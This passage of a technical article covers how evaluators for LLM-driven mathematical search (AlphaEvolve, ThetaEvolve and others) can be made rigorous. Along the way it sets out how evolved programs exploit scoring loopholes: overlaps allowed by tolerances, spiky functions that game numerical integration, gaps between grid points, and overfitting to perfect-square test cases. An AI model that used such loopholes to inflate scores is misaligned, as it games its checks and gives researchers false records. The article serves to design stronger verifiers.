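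It is much less clear whether ShinkaEvolve or ThetaEvolve leads. ShinkaEvolve's developers reported one value at a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and another at zero tolerance. Wang and colleagues quote ShinkaEvolve's result as 2.63598283 in one place and 2.635983283 in another, without stating the tolerance for either. ThetaEvolve is ahead of the first by 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ and behind the second by 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. If the smaller figure is the strict one, ThetaEvolve narrowly holds the record. Both gaps are several times smaller than the 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ that ShinkaEvolve's tolerance allows, so comparing a tolerant score with a strict one can't settle the question.

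The same caution applies to comparisons within the ThetaEvolve experiments. The best score was 2.6359857 with training and 2.6359834 without it. The difference, 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, is smaller than the 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ that the tolerance could add to the score in either run.

Published records also come rounded. The human record of 2.634 has only three decimals, and Georgiev and colleagues explain that the first AlphaEvolve publication truncated its packing because three decimals were enough to show an improvement. Others then refined the later decimals, and a brief new AlphaEvolve run beat those refinements. In the Thomson problem, which asks for the lowest-energy arrangement of electrons on a sphere, AlphaEvolve reached 43862.569780796766 for 306 electrons, against a published 43862.569780797. Georgiev and colleagues correctly call this a match, because AlphaEvolve's value equals the published one when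 rounded to the same nine decimals. A direct comparison of the printed digits would wrongly count it as a record.

The permitted overlap also depends on how the tolerance is written. Many programs compare squared distances to avoid a square root. If the test is d² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)² − t, the permitted overlap is about t / (2(r₁ + r₂)). That is about 2.5t for two circles of average size in this problem, and far more for very small ones. Two circles whose radii add up to less than √t, which is 0.001 when t = 10⁻⁶, pass the test even if they have the same centre.

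### Shrinking before scoring

An evaluator can remove the reward for overlaps by repairing the packing and scoring the repaired version:

1. Reject the output unless every number is finite, every centre lies in the square and every radius is positive.
2. For each pair, compute half the overlap, (r₁ + r₂ − d)/2. For each circle, compute how far it crosses a wall.
3. Let δ be the largest of these values, or zero if none is positive. Subtract δ + 10⁻¹² from every radius.
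4. Check all the constraints again with zero tolerance, and reject the packing if any fails or a radius is no longer positive.
5. Return the sum of the new radii, and store the new radii with it.

A candidate that adds 5 × 10⁻⁷ to every radius of a tight packing now gains nothing, because step 3 subtracts the same amount. The extra 10⁻¹² is thousands of times larger than the rounding error in a distance within the unit square, so a packing that passes step 4 is almost certainly valid in exact arithmetic. It lowers the sum of the radii by 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹, which is too small to affect any comparison in the table.

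Subtracting the same amount from every radius lowers the sum more than necessary if only one pair overlaps. Once the centres are fixed, every constraint is linear in the radii (r₁ + r₂ ≤ d for each pair, and r at most the distance to the nearest wall), so a linear program can find the largest possible sum of radii. An evaluator could accept only the centres from the candidate and compute the radii itself. The solver has its own tolerance, so the radii still need the final shrink.

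*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (September 2026) describes a verifier that shares no code with the solver. It tests walls and overlaps with zero tolerance, recomputes the sum, and applies a small shrink to remove precision artefacts. The targets came from Packomania, a database of best-known packings that Eckard Specht has maintained since 1998. The paper reports ten new records for numbers of circles between 101 and 114, with gains of 2.4 to 5.4 percent, and its author says Packomania accepted them.

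These records would have stood even under a less strict evaluator. For 101 circles, enlarging the radii within a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could add about 0.00005 to the score, and the new packing leads by 0.125. It is less clear what the records show about LLM-driven search, because the starting program beat all ten old records at iteration 0, before the language model had proposed anything. Probably nobody had worked very hard on these larger sizes. The later iterations raised the total over all 12 targets from 59.39 to 59.98, or 1 percent. On the other two targets, 26 and 32 circles, the system matched the existing records or came within 10⁻⁶ of them but did not beat them.

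Some packing evaluators contain a tolerance that their designers may not notice. For packing hexagons into a larger hexagon, Georgiev and colleagues minimised the size of the outer hexagon plus the total area of the overlaps, and write that they chose this penalty so that no local optimum contains an overlap. The penalty works when parallel sides overlap, because the area grows in proportion to the depth. But if a corner pokes into a neighbour's side to a depth of h, the overlap is a triangle with area about 1.7h². At h = 0.001 the penalty is 0.0000017, while the outer hexagon might shrink by closer to 0.001. Giving the penalty a larger weight makes the best depth smaller but never zero. Penalising depth instead of area would fix this, as would a strict check at the end.

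Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) took the strict approach to the same problem in *ImprovEvolve*, discarding any packing with an overlap. For 11 unit hexagons, they reached an outer side length of 3.9245, against 3.9249 from commercial optimisation software and 3.9301 from AlphaEvolve. They also ran another system's best program for 11 hexagons on 12, and the resulting hexagons overlapped. A program that gives valid output at one size can give invalid output at the next, so the evaluator has to check every output.

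### A tolerance that rejects and one that admits

The block-stacking problem is to stack n identical blocks of width 1 at the edge of a table so that the top one sticks out as far as possible. The known limit is Hₙ/2, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which a stack can approach but not reach if every balance condition is strict. Georgiev and colleagues print the scorer they gave AlphaEvolve for this problem, and it uses one tolerance constant in two opposite ways.

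The evaluator requires the centre of mass of the whole stack to be inside the table's edge by more than the tolerance, so it rejects some stacks that would barely stand. But at each block, it allows the centre of mass of everything above to be up to one tolerance beyond the block's end, so it accepts some stacks that would fall.

The evolved program used the constant in its own formula. It computes the ideal positions from the harmonic numbers and then moves every block back by twice the tolerance. The model's notes give the reason: the shift satisfies the strict condition at the table's edge. Counting the bottom block as k = 0, block k goes to

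½(Hₙ − Hₙ₋ₖ₋₁) − 2t,

and the top block scores ½Hₙ − 2t, slightly below the true limit. Here the tolerance led to an honest answer with a small safety margin.

The scorer would also have accepted a dishonest one. If every block above the table uses its full allowance of t, the balance equations give a top position arbitrarily close to

½Hₙ + t(Hₙ − 2).

H₄ is about 2.08, so the scorer accepts impossible overhangs from four blocks on. With 100 blocks, an accepted overhang can exceed the true maximum by 3.2t. The AlphaEvolve program shown doesn't exploit this, although the model had clearly read the constant. If the scorer subtracted the tolerance at every edge, the best accepted score would be ½Hₙ − tHₙ, and rounding errors much smaller than t could not produce a false record.

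The two uses of t also treat NaN differently. The check at the table rejects a stack if the average is at least −t, so a NaN passes. The checks higher up reject a stack unless the average lies between the bounds, so a NaN fails. A one-block stack gets only the table check, so a NaN position is returned as the score. In generalizer mode, one such score makes the whole average NaN.

### Margins, extra digits and intervals

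The remedy that takes the least computation, almost none, is a margin: the evaluator requires slightly more than the problem does, as in the shrink by 10⁻¹². This works whenever a good construction can lose a little of its score, as packings always can. It fails when the problem requires an equality. Cylinders that must touch can't also keep a safety distance, and there is no stricter version of the requirement that a point lie on a line.

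The next step is to use a software library that computes with higher precision, such as 50 digits instead of 16. This is typically many times slower. It shrinks rounding errors but doesn't remove them, so an equality check still needs a tolerance, although a much tighter one. Higher precision also helps diagnose suspicious results. If a score changes noticeably when the evaluator recomputes it with more digits, the original score was partly rounding error.

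Searching for kissing configurations can need more precision than doubles provide. The kissing number of a dimension is the largest number of unit spheres that can all touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. Georgiev and colleagues put the outer centres at distance 2 from the origin and, for each pair of centres at a distance d below 2, added a penalty of 2 − d to the loss. They needed a total loss below about 10⁻²⁰. The smallest nonzero value of 2 − d in doubles is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a nonzero loss of 10⁻²⁰ requires higher precision with this formula.

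Interval arithmetic guarantees that the true value lies between two computed bounds, whereas using more digits only makes an error less likely. The program stores a lower and an upper bound for every number, and after each operation it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. With three decimal places, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and multiplying by three gives the interval from 0.999 to 1.002, which contains the true value, 1. The evaluator accepts two circles only if the lower bound of the distance between their centers is at least the upper bound of r₁ + r₂. If the two intervals overlap, the check is inconclusive and the evaluator has to reject.

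Interval arithmetic therefore cannot determine whether touching circles overlap until the evaluator has shrunk them. After they shrink by 10⁻¹², intervals of width 10⁻¹⁵ are narrow enough to decide every pair. Longer calculations are harder because the intervals widen. If x lies between 0.333 and 0.334, an interval program that computes x − x returns the interval from −0.001 to 0.001 instead of 0, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. A complicated formula can produce bounds that are correct but too wide to use, and the evaluator's author then has to rewrite the formula or use more digits.

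### Integers and fractions

Arithmetic on fractions has no rounding error, and it is fast enough for many constructions. Every finite double is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. (The double that Python prints as 0.1 is 3602879701896397/36028797018963968.) An evaluator can therefore convert a candidate's numbers to fractions and check them exactly. In a packing of 26 circles, it would check 325 pairs for overlap using the condition (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)², which needs no square root. This would be too slow inside a search that tries millions of constructions, but checking only the winning one takes far less than a second.

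An evaluator that counts incidences between points and lines needs exact arithmetic from the start. The problem is to place n points and m lines to maximize the number of incidences, which are pairs of a point and a line that passes through it. In doubles, the point (0.1, 0.3) is not on the line y = 3x, because 3 × 0.1 evaluates to 0.30000000000000004. A tolerance would allow a far larger error than this missed incidence. A candidate could put 1,000 points into a tiny cluster and run 1,000 lines through it, and the evaluator would count a million incidences. The Szemerédi–Trotter theorem limits the true number to a constant times (n^(2/3)m^(2/3) + n + m), where the expression in parentheses is 12,000 for this example.

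Georgiev and colleagues restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts. AlphaEvolve, in generalizer mode, then readily found one of the main known constructions, a rectangular grid of points with lines chosen greedily to pass through as many points as possible.

The authors acknowledge that the restriction excludes some real configurations. Requiring whole numbers excludes nothing that fractions would allow, since multiplying all coordinates by a common denominator preserves every incidence. Vertical lines have no slope, but tilting the whole configuration slightly makes them representable. The evaluator loses only the configurations that need irrational coordinates. This could matter, because the known near-optimal constructions come from grids in various number fields, and some of those fields contain numbers such as √2. An evaluator can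 include these numbers by storing a + b√2 as the pair (a, b), with a and b rational. Two such numbers are equal only if both parts agree, and the product of (a, b) and (c, d) is (ac + 2bd, ad + bc), so the arithmetic stays exact.

Cohn and Elkies's linear programming bound for sphere packing needs fractions for a different reason. It is an upper limit on how densely equal spheres can fill n-dimensional space, and it comes from a function f that is zero or negative at every distance of at least r from the origin and whose Fourier transform is never negative. With the other terms fixed, a smaller r gives a stronger bound. In the AlphaEvolve experiment, f was a polynomial in the squared distance times a Gaussian. A Gaussian is always positive, so the evaluator had to find the polynomial's last sign change to get r.

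The difficulty is that good functions tend to have double roots, where the polynomial touches zero without crossing it. Consider

p(x) = x² − 2x + 1 − 10⁻²⁰.

The polynomial x² − 2x + (1 − 10⁻²⁰) is negative between 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 + 10⁻¹⁰. But in double precision, 1 − 10⁻²⁰ rounds to 1, and the polynomial becomes (x − 1)², which is never negative. An evaluator that misses a crossing like this at the outermost root places the last sign change too close to the origin and reports a bound that is too strong. Fractions keep the constant term exact, and a program can count the real roots of a polynomial with rational coefficients exactly.

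Georgiev and colleagues write that they "had to resort to extended precision and rational arithmetic" for this verifier. AlphaEvolve matched the older Cohn–Elkies values to four digits in low dimensions and improved on them in higher ones, but it did not set a new state of the art. On a related problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, the researchers tried a fast floating-point verifier, which they call leaky, and a slower one that used fractions.

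An evaluator can score every candidate with the fast version and run the exact version only when a construction is about to become the new best. New bests are rare, so this adds little computation. In search mode, an exact check at the end of the run would come too late, because the search would already have built later candidates on any invalid construction that the fast version had accepted.

### From a near-solution to an exact one

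Some constructions have no convenient exact coordinates. The search then ends with a very small loss, and someone has to prove that a true solution lies nearby. A small loss does not prove this on its own. For example, x² + 10⁻²⁰ equals 10⁻²⁰ at x = 0, but no real x makes it zero.

One general method uses Newton's method, which improves an approximate solution of a system of equations step by step:

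1. Draw a small box around the near-solution.
2. Use interval arithmetic to bound where one Newton-type step sends the points of the box.
3. If every point lands inside the box, a standard theorem says that some point stays where it is. With a suitably chosen step, that point solves the equations exactly.

The method correctly fails for x² + 10⁻²⁰, because the function is flat near 0 and the steps leave any small box. The method also needs as many unknowns as equations. The seven touching cylinders have one more unknown than equations, so we can fix one unknown and apply the method. Eight cylinders have fewer unknowns than equations, so even a tiny loss would give no reason to expect an exact solution nearby.

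AlphaEvolve reached its loss of 10⁻²³ for seven cylinders in two hours. Georgiev and colleagues compare this with an earlier paper by Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai, whose computations took about four months of processor time for one solution and a month for another. The comparison makes AlphaEvolve look better than it should, because the earlier paper also proved that its solutions exist.

Georgiev and colleagues have also yet to certify their results on spherical designs. A spherical t-design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial of degree up to t has the same average as over the whole sphere. AlphaEvolve found sets of 198 points for degree 19 and 234 points for degree 21, which would improve on the published values if certified. The evaluator accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸. They call these sets high-precision candidates and suggest using the exact-arithmetic library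 FLINT to certify them in future work.

AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on the kissing number in dimension 11 from 592 to 593 (the best upper bound is 868), and the new bound has a proof. Georgiev and colleagues refer to the AlphaEvolve white paper for the step from the approximate configuration to an exact one. The white paper's criterion is that if the smallest pairwise distance in a set of nonzero vectors is at least as large as the largest norm (length), then every two of the vectors form an angle of at least 60 degrees at the origin.

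To prove it, take two of the vectors, x and y, with |x| ≥ |y|. The criterion gives |x − y| ≥ |x|. Squaring both sides gives

|x|² − 2x·y + |y|² ≥ |x|²,

and therefore

2x·y ≤ |y|² ≤ |x||y|.

Since x·y = |x||y| cos θ, where θ is the angle between x and y, cos θ is at most 1/2 and θ is at least 60 degrees. If we centre a unit sphere at distance 2 from the origin along each vector, each of these spheres touches the unit sphere centred at the origin. Any two of their centres are 4 sin(θ/2) apart, which is at least 2, so the spheres don't overlap.

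Because the vectors may have different lengths, they can have whole-number coordinates. All squared lengths and squared distances are then integers, so the evaluator compares the smallest squared distance with the largest squared length without rounding.

A near-solution needs a little slack to meet the criterion after its coordinates are rounded to integers. Suppose all the vectors have length M and the smallest distance is M(1 + η). Rounding moves an 11-dimensional vector by at most √11/2 ≈ 1.66. The largest length is then at most M + 1.66 and the smallest distance at least M(1 + η) − 3.32, so the criterion holds whenever Mη is at least 5. With a slack of η = 10⁻¹⁰, scaling the vectors to a length of 5 × 10¹⁰ is enough. The squared lengths are then around 2.5 × 10²¹, which exceeds the 64-bit integer limit of about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. NumPy's standard integers wrap around past that limit, often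 without a warning, which makes the comparison meaningless. Python's built-in integers have no such limit.

A correct configuration with no slack can fail the integer-coordinate criterion. In the plane, for example, six circles fit around a seventh with every angle exactly 60 degrees. To pass, their centers would have to form a regular hexagon with whole-number coordinates, and none exists.

The best configuration in four dimensions has whole-number coordinates. It consists of the 24 vectors with two entries equal to 1 or −1 and two equal to 0. Their largest squared length and smallest squared distance are both 2, so the set passes with equality. The zero vector is also at distance √2 from each of them, so a program that checks only distances and lengths would accept it as a 25th vector, even though Musin proved that 24 is the maximum in four dimensions. The evaluator therefore needs a separate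 check that every vector is nonzero, as the criterion requires.

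## Checking conditions that must hold at every point

Exact arithmetic makes a check correct at the points it tests, but many problems require a condition to hold at infinitely many points. For example, a function might have to be positive everywhere, a polynomial to stay small on a whole circle, or a shape to stay inside a corridor throughout a movement. A program can test only finitely many points, and selection does not penalize violations between them.

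### Between the grid points

Suppose an evaluator requires a function to be positive on the interval from 0 to 1 and tests it at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function

f(x) = cos(2000πx)

equals 1 at every test point and −1 halfway between neighbours. It passes, although it is negative on half of the interval. An integral estimated from the same points comes out as 1, and the true integral is 0. Doubling the number of points catches this function, but cos(4000πx) then passes. A language model that sees the grid in its prompt can write such a function in one step. A numerical optimiser can also arrive at one blindly, because it adjusts the values at the grid points and nothing limits the values in between.

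Random test points reveal almost immediately that the cosine goes negative, since each has a 50 percent chance of landing where it does. They are much less likely to detect a narrow dip below zero. If the function is negative only on an interval of width one millionth, 1,000 random points have a 0.1 percent chance of hitting it.

Missed points matter less when one point is enough to show that a candidate works. Schmeisser's conjecture concerns polynomials whose zeros all lie in the unit disk. It states that every point in the convex hull of the zeros is within distance 1 of a critical point, where the derivative is zero. A single hull point more than distance 1 from every critical point would disprove it. Georgiev and colleagues tested only selected hull points, such as midpoints of segments. Skipping the rest could make the search miss a counterexample, but it could not make a polynomial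 that satisfies the conjecture look like one that violates it.

Crouzeix's conjecture carries the opposite risk. The score is a ratio whose denominator is the largest absolute value of a polynomial over a region of the complex plane. An evaluator that misses the maximum makes the denominator too small and the ratio too large, which could produce a false counterexample. AlphaEvolve never scored above the conjectured maximum of 2. Mathematicians have proved that the ratio cannot exceed 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, so a score above that would have pointed to a faulty evaluator.

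### Impossible scores on an autocorrelation problem

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried in their whole project asks for a function f whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays large for every shift t from 0 to 1. The score to maximise is the smallest value of

∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx

over those shifts, divided by the square of ∫ |f(x)| dx. The best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function it liked. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and reached "impossibly high scores".

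A simple function shows how a score can become impossible. Suppose the evaluator computes every integral exactly but tries only the shifts 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Let f consist of 11 spikes of height 1 and width w, placed at 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. At each tested shift at least one pair of spikes coincides, so the smallest overlap is w. The integral of f is 11w, and the score is

w / (11w)² = 1 / (121w).

With w = 0.001 this is 8.3, about 20 times the proven limit, and narrower spikes raise it further. At a shift of 0.05 no spikes overlap, so the true score is 0.

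Numerical integration opens a second loophole. The function sin²(1000πx) is zero at every multiple of 0.001, so an evaluator that samples it only at those points computes an integral of 0 instead of 1/2. If that integral is in the score's denominator, the score has no upper bound.

The experiment also gave the search unusually many chances to find such errors. Georgiev and colleagues had not yet thought of search mode, and they wanted each slow LLM call to trigger more evaluation. The evaluator therefore scored every function AlphaEvolve proposed, along with thousands of simple transformations of it. The researchers say this restricted the search and made it do badly. It probably also made exploits easier to find, because every proposal tested the integration code thousands of times.

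### Why step functions close the gap

As a remedy, Georgiev and colleagues propose allowing only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes. They did not test this on the same problem, but the format improved the known bounds on the related problems they tried.

It works because step functions are simple between the grid points. In the first autocorrelation inequality, for example, f is nonnegative on an interval of length 1/2, and the aim is to make the maximum of its autoconvolution f∗f small relative to (∫f)². The autoconvolution at t is the integral of f(x) f(t − x) over x.

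1. Slide one block of width h across another. The length they share grows linearly from 0 to h, then shrinks linearly back to 0.
2. A step function is a row of such blocks, so its autoconvolution is a weighted sum of triangles whose corners all lie on one grid. It is therefore a straight line between neighbouring grid points.
3. A straight line has its maximum at one of its ends, so the maximum of f∗f lies at a grid point.

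If f has n steps with heights a₁, …, aₙ, then h = 1/(2n). The autoconvolution at a grid point is h times b, where b is a sum of products of heights, and the integral of f is h times the sum of the heights. The score is

h · max(b) / (h · Σa)² = 2n · max(b) / (Σa)².

This is the scoring function in ThetaEvolve's prompt, and it is exact apart from rounding. For example, with two steps of heights 2 and 1, the values of b are 4, 4 and 1, and the score is 4 × 4/9 ≈ 1.78, which is better than the score of 2 for equal steps.

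The overlap in the earlier problem is also piecewise linear in t, so its minimum lies at a grid point or at an end of the range. The spikes give a candidate no advantage once the evaluator tests every grid shift. The same argument applies to two different step functions on the same grid. *EvoDuet* (2026), which describes a system that evolves web searches along with solutions, represents candidates for Erdős's minimum overlap problem as step functions that must have values between 0 and 1 and integral 1. Checking every height therefore checks the range condition at every point.

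Restricting candidates to step functions can miss better functions, but it cannot produce a false record. Allowing more steps reduces the loss. The second autocorrelation inequality shows how much the number of steps can matter. It asks how closely an autoconvolution can resemble a function that is constant on some set and zero elsewhere, with 1 as the upper limit. A step function by Boyer and Li, published in *An improved example for an autoconvolution inequality* (2025), beat AlphaEvolve's first result, and two longer ones followed:

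| Step function | Number of steps | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, first result | 50 | 0.8962 |
| Boyer and Li | 575 | 0.9016 |
| Jaech and Joseph | 2,399 | 0.9414 |
| AlphaEvolve, later result | 50,000 | 0.961 |

Better optimisation also contributed to these gains, so they don't measure the effect of the step count alone. On the first inequality, *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) lowered the bound to 1.50286 with 30,000 steps, compared with 1.50317 for AlphaEvolve. On the second, the same paper reached only 0.959.

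AlphaEvolve's 50,000-step function is so irregular that Georgiev and colleagues call it difficult to plot, but irregularity is not a reliable sign of an exploit. The irregular functions in their first experiment had false scores because the evaluator approximated the integrals. This function is equally irregular, but its score is valid because the evaluator can compute it exactly.

An evaluator can also accept arbitrary functions and convert them to step functions before scoring. Georgiev and colleagues did this for the Hausdorff–Young inequality, which limits the size of a function's Fourier transform relative to the size of the function. They sampled the candidate's function at regular intervals up to a cutoff and used the sampled values as the step heights. A narrow spike either vanishes or becomes a full-width step, and in both cases the evaluator scores the resulting step function. In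 some runs AlphaEvolve could choose the cutoff and the number of steps. This is safe only if the evaluator adjusts the rest of its integration to match, because a larger cutoff makes the Fourier transform oscillate faster, and a fixed set of integration points could miss the oscillations.

### Two mistakes that step functions do not prevent

The second inequality needs the integral of the squared autoconvolution, and the square of a straight line is a parabola. Values at the grid points are no longer enough. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives the exact contribution of a segment of width Δ with end values u and v:

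(Δ/3)(u² + uv + v²).

An author might use the trapezoidal rule instead, which gives (Δ/2)(u² + v²). This is too large by (Δ/6)(u − v)², so it rewards jagged autoconvolutions. A function with a single nonzero step is enough to exploit it. Its autoconvolution is a triangle with a true score of 2/3, but the trapezoidal rule gives exactly 1, which is the upper limit and higher than every record in the table.

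The other mistake occurred in a published result. The third autocorrelation inequality allows negative values of f and concerns the largest absolute value of f∗f. Wang and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's code took the absolute value of the maximum instead of the maximum of the absolute values. With heights 4 and −3, the values of b are 16, −24 and 9, so the code used 16 where the correct formula uses 24. The search could therefore let the autoconvolution become very negative without worsening its score.

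AlphaEvolve's announced bound was 1.4557, compared with an earlier 1.4581. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct formula to the corresponding step functions, both scored substantially higher than those numbers. Their own best function scored 1.4930 under that formula. The evaluator had checked every point, but its formula defined a different problem. Georgiev and colleagues list the two versions as separate problems, with a bound of 1.4688 for the one that takes absolute values first.

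### Turning samples into a guarantee

Some problems can't be reduced to checking a finite list of breakpoints. Georgiev and colleagues looked for polynomials with coefficients 1 and −1 whose absolute value on the unit circle |z| = 1 is as nearly constant as possible. One version minimises the largest absolute value on the circle divided by √(n + 1), where n is the degree. No polynomial can score below 1. The evaluator sampled the circle at K equally spaced points.

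Too few points can give a perfect score to an ordinary polynomial. At the four points 1, i, −1 and −i, the polynomial

p(z) = 1 + z + z² − z³

has absolute value exactly 2, so its score is 2/√4 = 1. Between those points |p| rises to 2.66, which makes the true score 1.33. Eight points would already have given 1.31.

A limit on how fast the function can change turns such samples into a guarantee. On the unit circle, a polynomial becomes a trigonometric polynomial, which is a sum of sines and cosines. Its degree n is the highest frequency in the sum. Bernstein's inequality states that its slope is at most n times its largest absolute value. (Bernstein first proved this with 2n, and Landau soon improved it to n, the best possible constant, according to *On Bernstein's inequality for polynomials* (2019).) The bound then follows in four steps:

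1. Let M be the true maximum and S the largest sampled value, both in absolute value.
2. The sample points are 2π/K apart, so one of them lies within π/K of the place where the maximum occurs.
3. Over that distance the function can fall by at most nM · π/K.
4. Therefore S ≥ M(1 − πn/K), and M ≤ S / (1 − πn/K).

For n = 100 and K = 3,142, πn/K is 0.1, so the true maximum is at most 1.11 times the sampled maximum. *Localized Kernel Methods for Signal Processing* (2025) gives a looser bound, in which the sampled maximum is at least half the true one if there are at least 4πn points.

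A sharper result, which goes back to Szegő in 1928, appears as a lemma in *Tight upper bound on d_GH(S¹, S²ᵏ⁺¹)* (2026). Near a peak of height M, a real trigonometric polynomial of degree n stays above M cos(nu) at distance u from the peak. The reason is that the slope has to be small near the peak, whereas Bernstein's inequality allows the steepest slope all the way. Putting u = π/K gives M ≤ S / cos(πn/K), as long as K is greater than 2n. For degree 100 the two factors compare as follows:

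| Sample points K | Factor from Bernstein | Factor from the cosine bound |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4.66 | 1.41 |
| 1,257 | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| 3,142 | 1.11 | 1.005 |
| 31,416 | 1.01 | 1.00005 |

At K = 2n the cosine bound gives no guarantee, and no other bound can, because a function can be zero at every sample point and still be large between them. For example, with n = 100, sin(100θ) is zero at 200 equally spaced points and reaches 1 between them.

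Both bounds depend on the degree, so the evaluator has to accept coefficients from the candidate rather than a function to call. If the candidate supplies arbitrary code, nothing limits how fast the output can change.

Georgiev and colleagues also tried to make the smallest value of |p| on the circle as large as possible. A minimum is harder to certify because the possible error depends on the largest value of |p|. Suppose the scaled maximum is 1.5 and the smallest sampled value is 0.6. With πn/K = 0.1, Bernstein's inequality guarantees only that the true minimum is at least 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. For degree 100, reducing the possible error to 0.01 would take about 47,000 sample points.

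Georgiev and colleagues used a mesh that balanced accuracy against speed during their runs, then checked the finished constructions with a larger K. This is a reasonable consistency test, but applying the cosine bound to the larger mesh would have made it a proof, up to rounding, with almost no extra work.

### Keeping a sofa inside a corridor

The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can pass around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. Gerver found a shape of area 2.2195, and Baek recently proved that no larger one exists. In Georgiev and colleagues' setup, AlphaEvolve proposes a path, a sequence of translations and rotations. The evaluator starts with a sofa that fills the corridor and removes every point that leaves the corridor along the way.

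Testing only the listed positions would make the problem trivial. A path could list just two positions, one before the corner and one after it. A rectangle of width 1 and length 100 fits at both and scores 100, although it cannot turn the corner.

The evaluator therefore has to check the movement between positions. For a three-dimensional version with two turns, Georgiev and colleagues represented the sofa as a cloud of points and smoothed the path so that each step was very small. They then rigorously verified which points stayed inside the corridor throughout, and counted only the cells that never left it. These cells have a total volume of at least 1.81, and the researchers estimate the sofa's volume at 1.84. The two earlier designs have estimated volumes of 1.7391 and 1.7699. The new sofa is very probably larger than both, since the 1.7699 estimate would have to be more than 2 percent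 too low for that design to reach 1.81.

One way to get such a guarantee is to add a safety margin. If a step moves the sofa by at most s and turns it by at most φ radians, a point at distance R from the centre of rotation moves by at most s + Rφ. A cube of side c extends c√3/2 from its centre. If the centre is farther than

s + Rφ + c√3/2

from every wall at the start of a step, the whole cube stays inside for the whole step.

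The margin reduces the volume that the evaluator can count. With c = 0.01, s = 0.001, φ = 0.001 and R = 2, the margin is about 0.012. A body of volume 1.84 has a surface area of at least 7.26 (the value for a sphere), so removing a layer of that thickness reduces the volume by at least about 0.085. The certified volume would then be below 1.76, too small to beat the older designs. Halving c, s and φ twice would reduce the loss to about 0.02. Each halving requires eight times as many cubes and twice as many steps, so the evaluator would do 256 times as much work. Splitting only the cubes near the surface avoids much of this extra work.

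Georgiev and colleagues rejected standard libraries for intersecting polytopes (solids with flat faces) because they were too slow and accumulated errors that were hard to control mathematically. The libraries often "blew up" after thousands of intersections. In the two-dimensional problem, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 percent of Gerver's area.

### Measuring the same area twice

A geometry library's answer is easier to trust when a second method confirms it. In the Kakeya needle problem, the goal is to position n thin triangles along a line so that their union has the smallest possible area. Each triangle has height 1, base width 1/n and its own slope. Georgiev and colleagues computed this area with the Python library shapely. They then validated the constructions by covering the plane with random points or a fine regular mesh and counting how many points fell inside a triangle.

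The two methods tend to fail in different ways. A polygon library can go wrong when many edges nearly coincide. Counting points on a regular mesh avoids that problem but can miss thin slivers. With 128 triangles, each is less than 0.008 wide at its base, so a mesh with a spacing of 0.01 could miss much of each one. An exploit would have to cause similar errors in both methods.

A comparison of the library's area with an estimate from random points is only as precise as the sampling. If the union covers 0.2 of a unit square, a million random points give its area with a standard error of 0.0004. The comparison would reveal a large error in the library but could not confirm an improvement of 0.0001. Reducing the standard error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many points.

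In the three-dimensional version, the score itself came from random sampling, and AlphaEvolve found smaller volumes than a standard construction for n up to 64. If the evaluator reuses the same random points, a search can fit its shapes between them, so the final volume should come from points not used in selection.

### When to pay for a certified bound

As with slow exact arithmetic, an evaluator needs a certified bound only for a construction that is about to become the new best. When the aim is a small maximum, samples are enough to rule out the others, because the sampled value is never higher than the true one:

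1. Compute the sampled maximum on a coarse grid. Reject the construction if this does not beat the best certified score so far.
2. Compute a certified upper bound for the maximum. If the bound beats the best certified score, accept the construction and store the bound as its score.
3. If the sampled value beats the record and the certified bound does not, double the number of points and repeat.
4. If the result is still undecided at a fixed limit, set the construction aside and do not let later candidates start from it.

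The size of the improvement determines how many sample points the check needs. To certify a gain of five parts in a million for a trigonometric polynomial of degree 100, the Bernstein bound needs about 63 million points. The cosine bound needs only about 99,000, so using a better inequality can save far more computation than speeding up the code.

The number of points an evaluator must check grows rapidly with dimension. Suppose a function changes by at most 100 per unit of distance and the evaluator must compute its minimum to within 0.01. This takes 5,000 points on an interval of length 1, about 50 million on a unit square, and about 650 billion in a unit cube. Interval arithmetic can help because it bounds a function over a whole cell at once, so the evaluator has to subdivide only the cells where the bound is inconclusive.

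When certification takes too much computation to run during the search, a related quantity with an exact formula can guide selection. Georgiev and colleagues did this for Rudin's problem about waves on a sphere, which asks how small a wave's highest peak can be relative to its average size. Finding the peak took a lot of computation, so they minimised the average of the wave's fourth power, which they could compute exactly. A low average does not rule out a tall, narrow peak, so a claim about the peak still needs a certified maximum in the acceptance check.

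## Scores measured on test cases: overfitting, noise and speed

Many evaluators have no mathematical object to check, so they run a candidate on test cases, measure how well or how fast it does, and use the result to estimate how it will do on untested cases. A program can misbehave between test cases just as a function can misbehave between grid points, but for programs there is usually no inequality like Bernstein's to limit how badly.

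### Test cases that cover too little

Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve to write a program that solves the tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (Problem 6) for every grid size n, but they scored the program only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found a program that was optimal for perfect squares and inconsistent for other sizes. Only 100 of the numbers from 1 to 10,000 are perfect squares, so the scoring left 99 percent of the sizes in that range untested.

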